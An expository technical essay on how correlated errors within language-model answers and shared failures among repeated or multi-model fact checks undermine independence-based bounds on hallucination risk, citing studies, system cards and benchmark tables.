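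Suppose an auditor finds 34 false claims and calculates an upper limit of 4.5%. Multiplying by ten gives at most 0.45 errors per biography, when the true average is 0.5. The limit on any-error risk for these biographies still holds, because their clustering keeps the true risk at 19%. But suppose another system uses the same kinds of claims in reports that each combine one claim about each of ten unrelated people. Errors within a report are then independent, and the true any-error risk is 40%. The product rule with a rate of 4.5% gives 37%, which is too low. (The union bound gives 45% and still holds, but only because it has some slack.)

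An audit that finds no errors can be even more misleading. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clustering raises the chance of seeing no failures. If an evaluator checks 100 claims from ten of the mixture's biographies, there is a 13% chance that all of them are true, compared with 0.6% under independence. After 100 clean results, the usual 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3%, well below the true rate.

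A common remedy is to put the effective sample size into the formula for independent claims, but Kaur warns that this is only an approximation. Here it replaces the 100 claims with 27 independent ones and gives a 25% chance of a clean audit, about twice the true value. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model, which draws each response's error rate from a smooth distribution. With the same average and correlation as the mixture, this model gives 11%, much closer to the true value.

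The number of responses also affects how reliable a confidence interval is. Anglin simulated samples of texts by different people, with a correlation of about 0.1 between a classifier's results on texts by the same person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, 95% intervals adjusted for the effective sample size contained the true accuracy 93.0% of the time. Also adjusting for the small number of people raised this to 94.7%. In an audit of claims, responses correspond to people, so checking many claims in a few long responses calls for a similar adjustment.

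Evaluators can account for correlation without estimating ρ separately by using a clustered standard error, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. It adds a term to the ordinary variance for each pair of results in the same group. In Miller's analysis of DROP, a test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the questions gave only as much information as about a ninth as many independent questions. The ratio was 1.10 on RACE-H, which also has several questions per passage, so evaluators can't assume that one correction fits every dataset.

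The right correction also depends on what is being compared. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individuals, 2,400 responses had an effective sample size of 407. But every model answered the same prompts, so clustering by prompt made comparisons between models more precise. An evaluator who compares two models' error rates on the same topics can similarly remove much of the effect of topic difficulty.

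### Which risk to bound

Bounding any-error risk makes sense when one mistake would ruin the result, as it would for an engineer who orders every part on a bill of materials without checking it. Positive correlation between errors lowers this engineer's risk, and the union bound holds even if the correlation is negative. Both the bound and the product rule still need error rates that are accurate for the engineer's own orders.

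For an editor who pays a fact-checker for each correction, the expected number of errors is more useful, and correlation doesn't change it. A batch of 100 biographies from the mixture has 50 errors on average, the same as under independence. The number of errors varies more from batch to batch, though, with a standard deviation of about 13 instead of 7.

An evaluator who can tolerate a wrong date but not a largely false biography should bound the risk of many errors. Assuming independence is most dangerous here, because it puts the risk of five or more errors at 0.006% when the true figure is 3.9%. Dividing the expected number of errors by five gives an upper limit of 10% that holds under any dependence between errors. If graded biographies are available, the evaluator can estimate the risk more closely by counting how many have at least five errors. Conformal calibration can then reduce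 the risk by setting a cut-off based on each biography's fifth-highest-scoring false claim.

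## How strongly do errors in one response go together?

The within-response correlation of 0.30 in the two-topic mixture comes from invented error rates. Researchers have found that errors in real answers cluster strongly for some systems and hardly at all for others. They rarely report ρ, but several give enough counts to compare their results with what independent errors would produce.

Suppose a response makes many claims, each with a small chance of being false, and errors are independent. If the average response has m errors, the chance that a response has at least one is about 1 − e^(−m). The product rule approaches this formula when there are many small risks. For half an error per response, the formula gives 39%, close to the 40% the product rule gives for ten claims that each have a 5% chance of being false. If fewer responses than this contain errors, the errors are clustered. Either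 claims in one response tend to fail together, or some responses have many more claims than others.

### Errors per faulty answer

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools up to 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They asked each tool five questions, from a broad request for the main arguments to a request for details of particular court cases, using 10, 100 and 300 documents. Two tools produced 15 responses each, and ChatGPT produced ten because it accepted at most 100 documents. One of the researchers checked every sentence.

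Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one hallucination, usually a statement that the documents didn't support. The table compares each tool's results with those expected from independent errors at the same average rate.

| Tool | Faulty responses | Errors per faulty response | Faulty responses if independent | Errors per faulty response if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 15 (40%) | 4 | 80% | 2.0 |
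| NotebookLM | 2 of 15 (13%) | 3 | 33% | 1.2 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1.5 | 45% | 1.3 |

(The paper prints "4 of 10" for Gemini and "6 of 15" for ChatGPT, but these counts must be swapped, since Gemini gave 15 responses and ChatGPT ten. The corrected counts imply 36 errors in total, which fits the paper's statement that five errors made up 14% of them.)

Gemini and ChatGPT responses are equally likely to contain at least one error, but a faulty Gemini response contains, on average, more than twice as many errors as a faulty ChatGPT response. Gemini's errors are strongly clustered, while ChatGPT's are close to independent. The NotebookLM figure is based on only two faulty responses. Because the study covers one topic and used one annotator, it is better evidence that clustering can differ between tools than of how strongly any one tool's errors cluster.

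Some of the clustering probably comes from the questions. On the most specific one, Gemini and ChatGPT both made errors regardless of how many documents they had, so that question alone accounts for half of each tool's faulty responses. The tools also tended to make certain kinds of error, such as adding unsupported remarks about a document's intended audience or presenting a senator's opinion as fact. A tool that does this for one document may do it for the next, so an answer may contain several such errors even if the earlier ones didn't cause the later ones.

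*HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) found much less clustering in 4,000 Arabic answers from Fanar-1-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model. Experts marked the exact words that were wrong in each answer. They found 2,419 errors in 1,789 faulty answers, and only 396 of those answers (22%) had more than one. Across all 4,000 answers, the average was 0.60 errors per answer. If errors occurred independently at that rate, 45% of answers would be faulty, which matches the actual share.

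The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the four subjects differ.

| Subject (1,000 answers each) | Errors marked | Faulty answers | Faulty answers if independent | Errors per faulty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islamic knowledge | 686 | 49.7% | 49.6% | 1.4 |
| History | 399 | 35.3% | 32.9% | 1.1 |
| Science | 528 | 46.4% | 41.0% | 1.1 |
| Geography | 806 | 47.5% | 55.3% | 1.7 |

Errors cluster somewhat in geography. In history and science, more answers are faulty than the formula predicts. This doesn't necessarily mean that one error makes another less likely, because the formula assumes many claims per answer and these answers were short, averaging 36 words if faulty and 27 if not. An answer with one claim can't contain two errors, so if every answer had one claim and 40% of those claims were false, 40% of answers would be faulty, while the formula would give 33%.

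The marking rules may also hide some clustering. Annotators marked errors separately only if they were independent, so a mistake and the details that follow from it may count as one error. They also marked an unusable answer as a single error, although only 1.5% of errors were nonsensical or irrelevant answers. The low number of errors per faulty answer therefore doesn't show that errors in a long Arabic biography would be independent.

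### Runs of right and wrong facts

The order of errors is more informative than their number. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* tested 16 open models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, by asking for five facts about a topic in one request. Half of the 600 topics came from Wikipedia's most viewed pages and half from its least viewed. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged these answers and agreed with a human on 95% of them.

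Accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth. It also depended on the preceding answers. A fact was right 45% of the time if the previous one was right, and 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row. Only the fifth fact can follow four correct ones, so 57% is nearly double its usual accuracy of 30%. Accuracy was 30% if the previous fact was wrong and 24% after three wrong facts in a row.

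The difference between 45% and 30% gives a rough estimate of 0.15 for the correlation between neighbouring facts, half the correlation in the two-topic mixture. Neighbouring facts have similar positions, so the decline with position explains some of this 0.15, but only about a tenth. Differences between the 16 models probably account for some of the rest, because a weaker model is more likely to get both facts wrong.

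The paper calls these patterns momentum and treats them as confirmation that errors lead to further errors, but topics of unequal difficulty would produce the same patterns. Suppose models get 57% of facts right on half the topics and 18% on the other half, and that errors are independent within each topic. The table shows that this model closely matches the measurements, even though no error in it causes another.

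| Preceding facts | Measured accuracy of the next fact | Accuracy with two kinds of topic |
|---|---|---|
| Last one wrong | 30% | 31% |
| Last four right | 57% | 57% |
| Last one right | 45% | 48% |
| Last three wrong | 24% | 24% |

As in the mixture of well-known and obscure people, earlier answers only indicate how hard the topic is. The two accuracies were fitted to the data, so the match doesn't prove that topic difficulty is the only cause, but it does mean that the runs are not evidence that one error causes another.

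The fall in accuracy with position is also hard to interpret, since OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the questions and may have put easier facts first.

### Calculating with OpenAI's two error rates

The figures in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card cover larger models and real requests. For o3, 12.7% of claims were wrong and the average response had 7.7 correct claims. Since 87.3% of claims were correct, the average response had about 8.8 claims in total. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one error in a response that long would be 1 − 0.873^8.8, or about 70%. In OpenAI's chart, 22.0% of o3's responses had a major error.

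| Model | Claims per response | Any-error risk if independent | Responses with a major error | Share of errors that would be major if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 7.5 | 29% | 4.8% | 14% |
| gpt-5-main | 6.5 | 48% | 11.6% | 19% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.8 | 70% | 22.0% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 7.8 | 66% | 20.6% | 23% |

The claim-level rate includes minor and major errors, but the response-level rate includes only major ones, so the difference between 70% and 22% is not necessarily evidence of strong clustering. The last column shows how independent errors could produce both rates. If 22% of o3's errors were major, about 2.8% of its claims would contain a major error, and independent errors at that rate would affect 22% of responses.

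Clustering alone is a less plausible explanation. If all of gpt-5-thinking's errors were major, the 4.8% of responses with errors would have to contain about seven errors each, while responses average only 7.5 claims. Many of the errors must therefore have been minor, unless the faulty responses were unusually long. The probability that a gpt-5-thinking response contains any error could be anywhere from 4.8%, if every response with a minor error also had a major one, to the union bound of 34%.

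Differences in length can also make independent errors look clustered. Suppose half of a model's responses have one claim and half have 17, and each claim has an independent 12.7% chance of being wrong. The any-error risk is 51%, but a calculation based on the average of nine claims gives 71%. Someone who knew only the averages would attribute the gap to clustering.

The grading adds further uncertainty. OpenAI used a language model with web access to grade the claims, and human reviewers agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more errors correctly than the humans did. Even so, the 25% disagreement rate is about twice GPT-4o's claim-level error rate of 12.9%, the highest of the four models. If the grader marks true claims as errors at random, it scatters errors across responses and makes them look less clustered than they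 are.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, from December 2025, again charts the share of claims with any factual error and the share of responses with a major one. In a news summary of the card, Lyubimova gives these as 0.8% and 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Since 5.8% is about seven times 0.8%, the union bound implies that the average response had at least seven claims. Applying the product rule requires the actual number of claims, because independent errors at this rate would affect 8% of responses with ten claims and 21% of those with thirty.

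OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that 93.9% of answers were without errors with web search and 88.0% without it, which implies error rates of 6.1% and 12.0%. The error rate with search for the earlier GPT-5.1 Thinking is 8.8%, the same figure Lyubimova gives for responses with a major error, so "without errors" probably means without major errors.

Figures from different cards aren't comparable. In the August card, GPT-5 Thinking has errors in 4.5% of claims and major errors in 4.8% of responses. In Lyubimova's summary, the first rate has fallen to 1.1% and the second has risen to 7.3%. OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the way it splits responses into claims.

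By July 2026, the factuality section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had no claim-level rate. It reports whether a response contains any error, as the GPT-6 Astra card does, and whether the model repeats the specific error a user had flagged in an earlier model's answer. The any-error rate is the right response-level measure for studying clustering, but it must be combined with a claim-level rate and a claim count from the same responses.

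### Ignorance, habits and contagion

Errors can go together because they share a cause or because one leads to another, which we can call contagion. If a model invents a chemist's birth date and names the wrong prize because it knows little about the chemist, correcting the date wouldn't make it any more likely to get the prize right. With contagion, the model might have got the prize right if it hadn't already written something false.

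In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found a possible internal source of the first kind of failure. They identified patterns of activity inside language models that depend on whether the model recognizes a person, film or other entity. By strengthening these patterns, they could make a model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about entities it didn't.

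*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Activity associated with declining to answer was on by default, and recognizing a familiar name suppressed it. A model can therefore answer wrongly when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the facts the user wants. In a biography, one such failure could put every claim at risk of being a guess. Both studies show how a common cause could work, but neither measured how many errors in ordinary long answers come from it.

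The best-known early evidence of contagion is *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), by Zhang, Press and colleagues. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a number is prime. The models often gave a wrong answer immediately and then supported it with false statements, such as an incorrect factorization. When the researchers showed them these statements separately, ChatGPT recognized 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognized 87%. Ignorance can't easily explain the mistakes that the models recognized.

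Those models gave an answer before working it out, which models that reason first don't have to do. Sinha and colleagues, who call contagion "self-conditioning", found none in reasoning models on their running-total task. Contagion may therefore be weaker in current reasoning models, at least on tasks like that one.

### Separating contagion from difficulty

Researchers can isolate contagion by changing earlier answers while keeping everything else the same. Amit and colleagues did this with a task in which a model reads a string of the letters A, T, C and G and replaces each with its partner in DNA, swapping A with T and C with G. Each output letter depends on a single input letter, so an experimenter can change an earlier output without changing the correct answer to any later one.

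Before making any changes, they saw the usual pattern across their tasks. When 15% of the earlier entries were wrong, the next was right only about half the time. Hard problems could produce this pattern even if earlier errors don't cause later ones. Their scoring could also exaggerate it, because it compares entries by position. If a model skips one letter, every later letter is out of place, and most count as wrong.

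The researchers chose a position in an answer, corrupted some correct letters before it or fixed some wrong ones, and had the model produce the letter at that position again. They then compared the new letter with the original. Because the model, prompt and position were the same, differences in difficulty or length couldn't explain the change in accuracy.

Corrupting earlier letters lowered accuracy more than fixing them raised it. After adjustment for each other, the share of errors in the whole preceding answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. Accuracy also declined with length, independently of earlier errors, but 95% of that decline had occurred by about 67 letters. Removing the control for earlier errors increased the estimated decline only from 43 to 50 percentage points.

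This is good evidence that contagion exists, because it comes from an intervention, but the size of the effect may not carry over to biographies. A model converting a long string has to keep track of its place. It may use its earlier output to do this, so corrupted letters could make it lose its place. A model writing a biography has no such place to keep track of when it moves from a chemist's birthplace to a prize.

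Comparing short and long answers gives weaker evidence, but it tests models on real facts. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, the short and long answers about the same fact were both right or both wrong 73% to 78% of the time for nearly every model. If a model got 45% of short answers and 38% of long ones right, and errors in the two were unrelated, the answers would match only 51% of the time. For every model, both answers were wrong more often than both were right. Much of the error in long answers therefore seems to come from facts that the models also got wrong when asked directly, where there were no earlier mistakes in the answer to influence them.

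An evaluator could run a sharper test on the same data by taking only the facts that a model gets right when asked about each one separately, and checking whether it still gets them wrong more often after an error in the long answer. If it does, ignorance of those facts wouldn't explain the connection, though less secure knowledge of some topics still might.

### Measurements still missing

None of these studies reports the within-response correlation between claims in a leading model's long factual answers to ordinary requests. Calculating it would require published verdicts on every claim, grouped by response, instead of only averages. The same data would show how many responses have three, five or ten errors, and whether closely related claims, such as a birth date and a birthplace, are wrong together more often than unrelated ones.

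Sampling two answers to each prompt would help show why errors go together. Suppose 5% of birth dates and 5% of birthplaces are wrong, and both are wrong in 1.69% of biographies, which is a correlation of 0.30. If we then pair the birth date from one biography with the birthplace from another biography of the same person, and both are wrong in 1.2% of pairs, the correlation across answers is 0.20. An error in one answer can't influence the other answer, so this part must come from the person or the prompt. The remaining 0.10 arises while the model writes a particular answer.

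Part of that remainder comes from common causes rather than contagion. For example, a model might confuse the chemist with someone of the same name in one answer but not in the other, which would make several claims wrong together. To measure contagion alone, researchers would need to repeat the DNA experiment with biographies. They would replace a correct birth date with a wrong one, let the model continue, and count the later errors. They would have to count separately any claims that depend on the date, such as the chemist's age at graduation, because a correct calculation from a false date still gives a false age.

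## Do repeated checks fail independently?

Many systems try to lower the per-claim error rate before it is used in a bound. They sample several answers to the same question, take a vote, or ask other models to verify each claim. If a system deletes every claim that at least one check rejects, a false claim survives only when all the checks miss it. Positive correlation between the checks' errors makes this more likely, so assuming independence underestimates the risk.

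### The repetition lemma

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, set out the independent calculation. They consider tasks with a fixed input, a fixed prompt and a definite test of correctness, such as finding a particular word in a text. The system sends the prompt N times, each time in a fresh context window, so that no run can see another's output. If each run is correct with probability p (here the chance of being right, not the error rate), the probability that all N runs are wrong is

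(1 − p)ᴺ.

With p = 70% and five runs, this is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

The lemma implies that a correct answer will probably appear among the five, but it doesn't identify which one is correct. Picking one of the five at random is still right only 70% of the time. A correct answer can be present but hard to pick out. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%.

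Rautenberg and Schippkus therefore add a model that judges each answer and take a majority vote over several of its judgments. If a judge accepts 25% of wrong answers and its votes are independent, a majority vote of 17 accepts only about 1.2% of wrong answers. Their experiments matched their formulas, but the judges were simulated by a program that flipped the true label with probability 0.25, independently each time. The match therefore doesn't show whether the errors of real judges are independent.

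For a single question, it is reasonable to assume that the runs are independent, because each is a fresh random draw. But p varies between questions, and it is zero for a question that the model always gets wrong. The lemma excludes such questions by requiring p to be above zero. An evaluator who puts an average p into the formula applies it to those questions anyway.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured both kinds of variation on questions that ask for a rough numerical estimate. Repeated draws varied almost independently around a model's average answer to a question, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. The errors of two draws from the same model had a correlation of 0.91 across questions, because a model that overestimates a quantity once tends to overestimate it every time. The correlation was 0.59 for draws from two different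 models.

### A floor under three checks

Suppose three checks each miss 10% of false claims. If they err independently, 0.1³ = 0.1% of false claims survive. Now suppose that 5% of false claims are misconceptions that every check misses, perhaps because many websites repeat them, and that each check independently misses 5.3% of the rest. Each check still misses 10% of false claims overall, so testing the checks one at a time would give the same results as before. But the share of false claims that survives all three is

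5% + 95% × 0.053³ ≈ 5.01%,

which is fifty times as many.

| Number of checks | False claims that survive if checks are independent | False claims that survive with shared misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

The second check removes nearly half of the false claims that the first one missed, and later checks remove almost none. In general, if every check misses the same share s of false claims and each check independently misses a share m of the rest, K checks leave s + (1 − s)mᴷ, which never falls below s. Even if each check independently had a 10% chance of catching a given misconception, three checks would still miss 73% of them.

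The floor also applies to a whole response. Suppose a draft has twenty claims and 5% of such claims are false, so the union bound is 100% before any checks. With three independent checks, 0.005% of claims would be both false and undetected, and the bound would fall to 0.1%. With the shared misconceptions, about 0.25% of claims are false and undetected, so the bound is 5%. That is still useful, but more checks of the same kind can't bring it below 5%. Getting it to about 1% would take a new check that catches four in five of the misconceptions, or a model that makes a fifth as many errors. As with *CGRiC*'s allowance for verifier error, the evaluator multiplies the claims' error rate by a miss rate, but this must be the rate at which all the checks miss the same false claim.

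A system that deletes a claim after one rejection also loses true claims. If each check independently rejects 5% of true claims, three checks delete 14% of them, while a majority vote deletes only 0.7%. But the majority vote also passes more false claims, 2.8% of them if the checks are independent and 5.8% with the misconceptions. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that adding voters can't remove such a floor on the error rate if a shared cause makes voters more likely to be wrong than right on some questions. If the shared cause only makes voters less accurate, and each is still right more often than not, the majority vote still converges on the truth as voters are added.

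### Asking the same model again

A system can easily get more checks by asking one model several times. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, collected 52,500 judgments from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, under three versions of the prompt, one of which omitted the reference answer. On a dataset with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, judgments of the same item had correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten judgments were worth only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

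Zhang and Martinez then compared two ways of estimating a judge's error rates without human labels. Both infer the rates from how many times out of ten the judge accepts each answer. The binomial model assumes that the judgments of an answer are independent once we know whether it is right. The beta-binomial model gives each answer its own chance of acceptance, so it allows for wrong answers that the judge accepts almost every time.

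The researchers checked both models against human labels in 42 combinations of judge, prompt and dataset. The binomial model understated the total error (the false acceptance rate plus the false rejection rate) in all 42, by a median of 31 percentage points. None of its 95% intervals for the false acceptance rate contained the value calculated from human labels. The binomial model assumes that errors are independent, which would make a judge almost never accept a wrong answer ten times out of ten. When a judge does so, the model treats the unanimous verdict as evidence that the answer is right.

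The beta-binomial model did better, but it still understated the total error in 26 of the 42 combinations, and its median error across all 42 was 13 points. It did worst with judges that accepted right answers hardly more often than wrong ones. The language models tested were fairly small, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the correlations may differ for leading models.

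A larger model can also repeat its mistakes. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed sets of 50 answers to graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of these sets, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Prompting the smaller GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step cut its error rate in such high-agreement sets from 39% to 28%. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that reasoning makes a model wrong less often but concentrates the errors that remain, which hurts voting. Reasoning can therefore lower p while making repeated checks less useful for catching the remaining errors.

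### How often different models share a mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. On Colombian legal questions, models that answered a question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

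These percentages describe cases where the models are already wrong. A check on a single claim can only accept or reject it, so two checks that miss a false claim always agree. A bound depends on how often both checks miss a false claim.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this directly. If two checks miss shares m₁ and m₂ of false claims, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

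P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

In the three-check example, any two checks have r = 0.47, so the chance that both miss an error is 1% + 0.47 × 9%, or about 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters on five datasets. After they adjusted for some models' tendency to answer "yes", an average of 13.3% of false claims were accepted by both models in a pair, compared with 9.3% if the models' errors had been independent.

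That gap is much smaller than in the example, partly because each of these models missed many false claims. Dependence matters more when each check misses few. With the same average correlation of about 0.25, two checks that each miss 10% of false claims would both miss 3.25% of them, more than three times the 1% expected if they were independent.

The gap also grows with the number of checks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as correct. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. This 5.1% is not directly comparable to the floor in the example, because it is a share of all items rather than of false claims. A typical judge was wrong on 32% of items, so all nine shared about one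 in six of its mistakes, compared with one in two in the example. Kohli's sample deliberately included sentences that people disagreed about, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

*The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) used questions closer to ordinary fact-checking. Four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer to 172 of them (5.7%).

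An evaluator can't work out the rate of these joint failures from data on pairs of models. If three checks each miss 10% of false claims and every pair misses 5.3% together, all three could miss anything from 0.5% to 5.3%. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point and shows its effect on 67 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on 2.3% of 330 mathematics problems. They all failed on 5.2%, although that is only 17 problems.

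The effective number of votes (the effective sample size applied to judges) isn't a safe substitute either. By this measure, Kohli's nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The three checks in the example are equivalent to 1.54. Raising their 10% miss rate to that power gives a survival rate of 2.9% for false claims, but the actual rate is 5%.

### Different models, retrieval and deterministic checks

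Defenders of repeated checking reply that these results come from checks that are too much alike. Even critics of voting partly agree. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling one model 25 times or pooling five models in *Consensus is Not Verification*, but they expect better results from systems that consult outside evidence, run tools, or combine models with truly separate training. Models from different makers may not be separate enough. When the researchers showed models random strings of characters and asked them to pick one of four options, with no right answer to find, some pairs' choices still had correlations of up to 0.35.

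The data support using different models, but the gains are modest. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judge configurations labelled product data. Their errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. But in Kohli's tests, the best individual judge matched or outperformed the panel.

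*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of five models chosen for their diversity with otherwise similar groups. When both kinds of group answered the same number of questions by majority vote, the diverse groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions and the others gave 15.4. When at least four of the five models had to agree, which is closer to a system where one check can reject a claim, the diverse groups gave 5.0 and the others 5.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

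Gorbett and colleagues' results help to explain why. They also tested probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its answer. Pairing probes from different model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second check's accuracy matters as well as its independence. If two checks each miss 10% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 4.2% of false claims get past both. Replacing one with a check that misses 20% raises that share to 5.1%, even if the correlation falls to 0.26.

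Retrieval can correct a misconception that several models learned in training, but it can also give them a new shared source of error. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026), models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta read the same packet of search results and answered 1,189 questions about whether an event had happened. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, and the best voting method was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the best single model. Kota didn't test separate searches, so we can't tell how much of the correlation came from the shared packet.

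Agreement was still informative. When the three models agreed with high confidence, on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. That would be good enough for many uses, but twenty claims, each with a 2.1% error rate, would have a union bound of 43%.

Checks also stop being independent if the models doing them can see one another's answers. When Kota let the models see each other's reasoning and revise, accuracy fell to 76%, because models that had been right switched to wrong answers that were stated confidently. In *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026), three models revised a text in turn. The hallucination score fell from 0.42 to 0.27, but factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769.

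Deterministic checks are the most plausibly independent. A program that calculates a chemist's age from two dates, or looks up a prize in an official list, doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. It can still fail if the record is wrong or if a model matches the claim to the wrong person. The most direct evidence comes from code. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) replaced one of seven judges' votes with the result of running some tests. Replacing a judge on the majority side raised the panel's accuracy from 82.4% to 85.6%, and all of the gain came from votes split four to three. The tests alone were right 87.6% of the time, but they came from the same test suite that defined a correct program, an advantage a fact-checker wouldn't have.

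Shu's result also shows that a deterministic check lowers the floor only if it can reject a claim by itself, because one more vote can't overturn a mistake that all seven judges make.

An evaluator can estimate the floor for a particular set of checks by running them all on claims already known to be false and counting how many pass every check. If none of about 300 false claims pass, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such claims would. If 5% of a model's claims are false, people would have to check about 6,000 claims to find 300 false ones. Planting false claims takes less work, but planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own.

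Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial test that needs no human labels. It gives two models pairs of claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models jointly accepted was false, but this test could certify only 2% to 11%. It misses shared errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count doesn't show that the floor is low.

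## Does a bound that holds on average hold for the topic asked about?

Error rates, miss rates and cut-offs all come from a sample of prompts, so a bound built on them holds on average over similar prompts. The risk on a particular topic can be much higher. A guarantee has conditional validity if it holds within a given topic or group of prompts, and none of the three approaches provides this without extra work.

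Suppose a system filters its responses, but false claims remain in 2% of responses to common prompts and 82% of responses to rare ones. If rare prompts make up a tenth of the traffic, the overall risk is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10%,

which exactly meets a 10% target. People who ask about rare topics still get a faulty response about four times out of five. The system also misses its target as soon as the share of rare prompts grows. Each extra percentage point of rare prompts adds 0.8 points of risk, so if they reach a fifth of the traffic, the risk is 18%.

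Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This can happen if the predictions are right often enough for older patients.

In the mixture of well-known and obscure people, the product rule and the union bound both give values far too low for an obscure person. But as bounds on the average risk, they are loose enough to hold even if a third of requests were about obscure people. Conformal calibration has almost no slack because it removes only as many claims as the target requires, so a small increase in the share of hard prompts can push the risk above the target.

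### Error rates by topic and setting

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, checked 800 responses from 400 real conversations with 25 models. Overall, 31.4% of the responses were faulty, but the rate was 60% for mathematics and number problems, 60% for dates and times, and 42% for questions about AI models and machine learning. These rates include responses that didn't do what the user asked. Only 157 responses (20%) contradicted known facts. The conversations date from 2023 and average 17 per topic across 24 topics, so the figures are better evidence that error rates differ by topic than of how often current models err.

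In the same data, the average is a poor guide for a particular user. Each conversation had two responses, and the 251 faulty responses came from 163 conversations, so both responses were faulty in 88 of them. If one response was faulty, the other was faulty 70% of the time, compared with only 14% if the first was sound. Some of this difference comes from the topics and some from the models, since a user who got a weak model probably had it for both responses.

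*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on deliberately difficult questions in four fields, with two follow-up questions in each conversation. Models had to cite sources, and a claim counted as a hallucination if its source didn't exist or didn't support it, even if the claim was true. The table gives the share of claims that were hallucinations, except for coding, where it gives the share of responses with an invented package, function or similar error.

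| Model | Legal cases | Research questions | Medical guidelines | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% |

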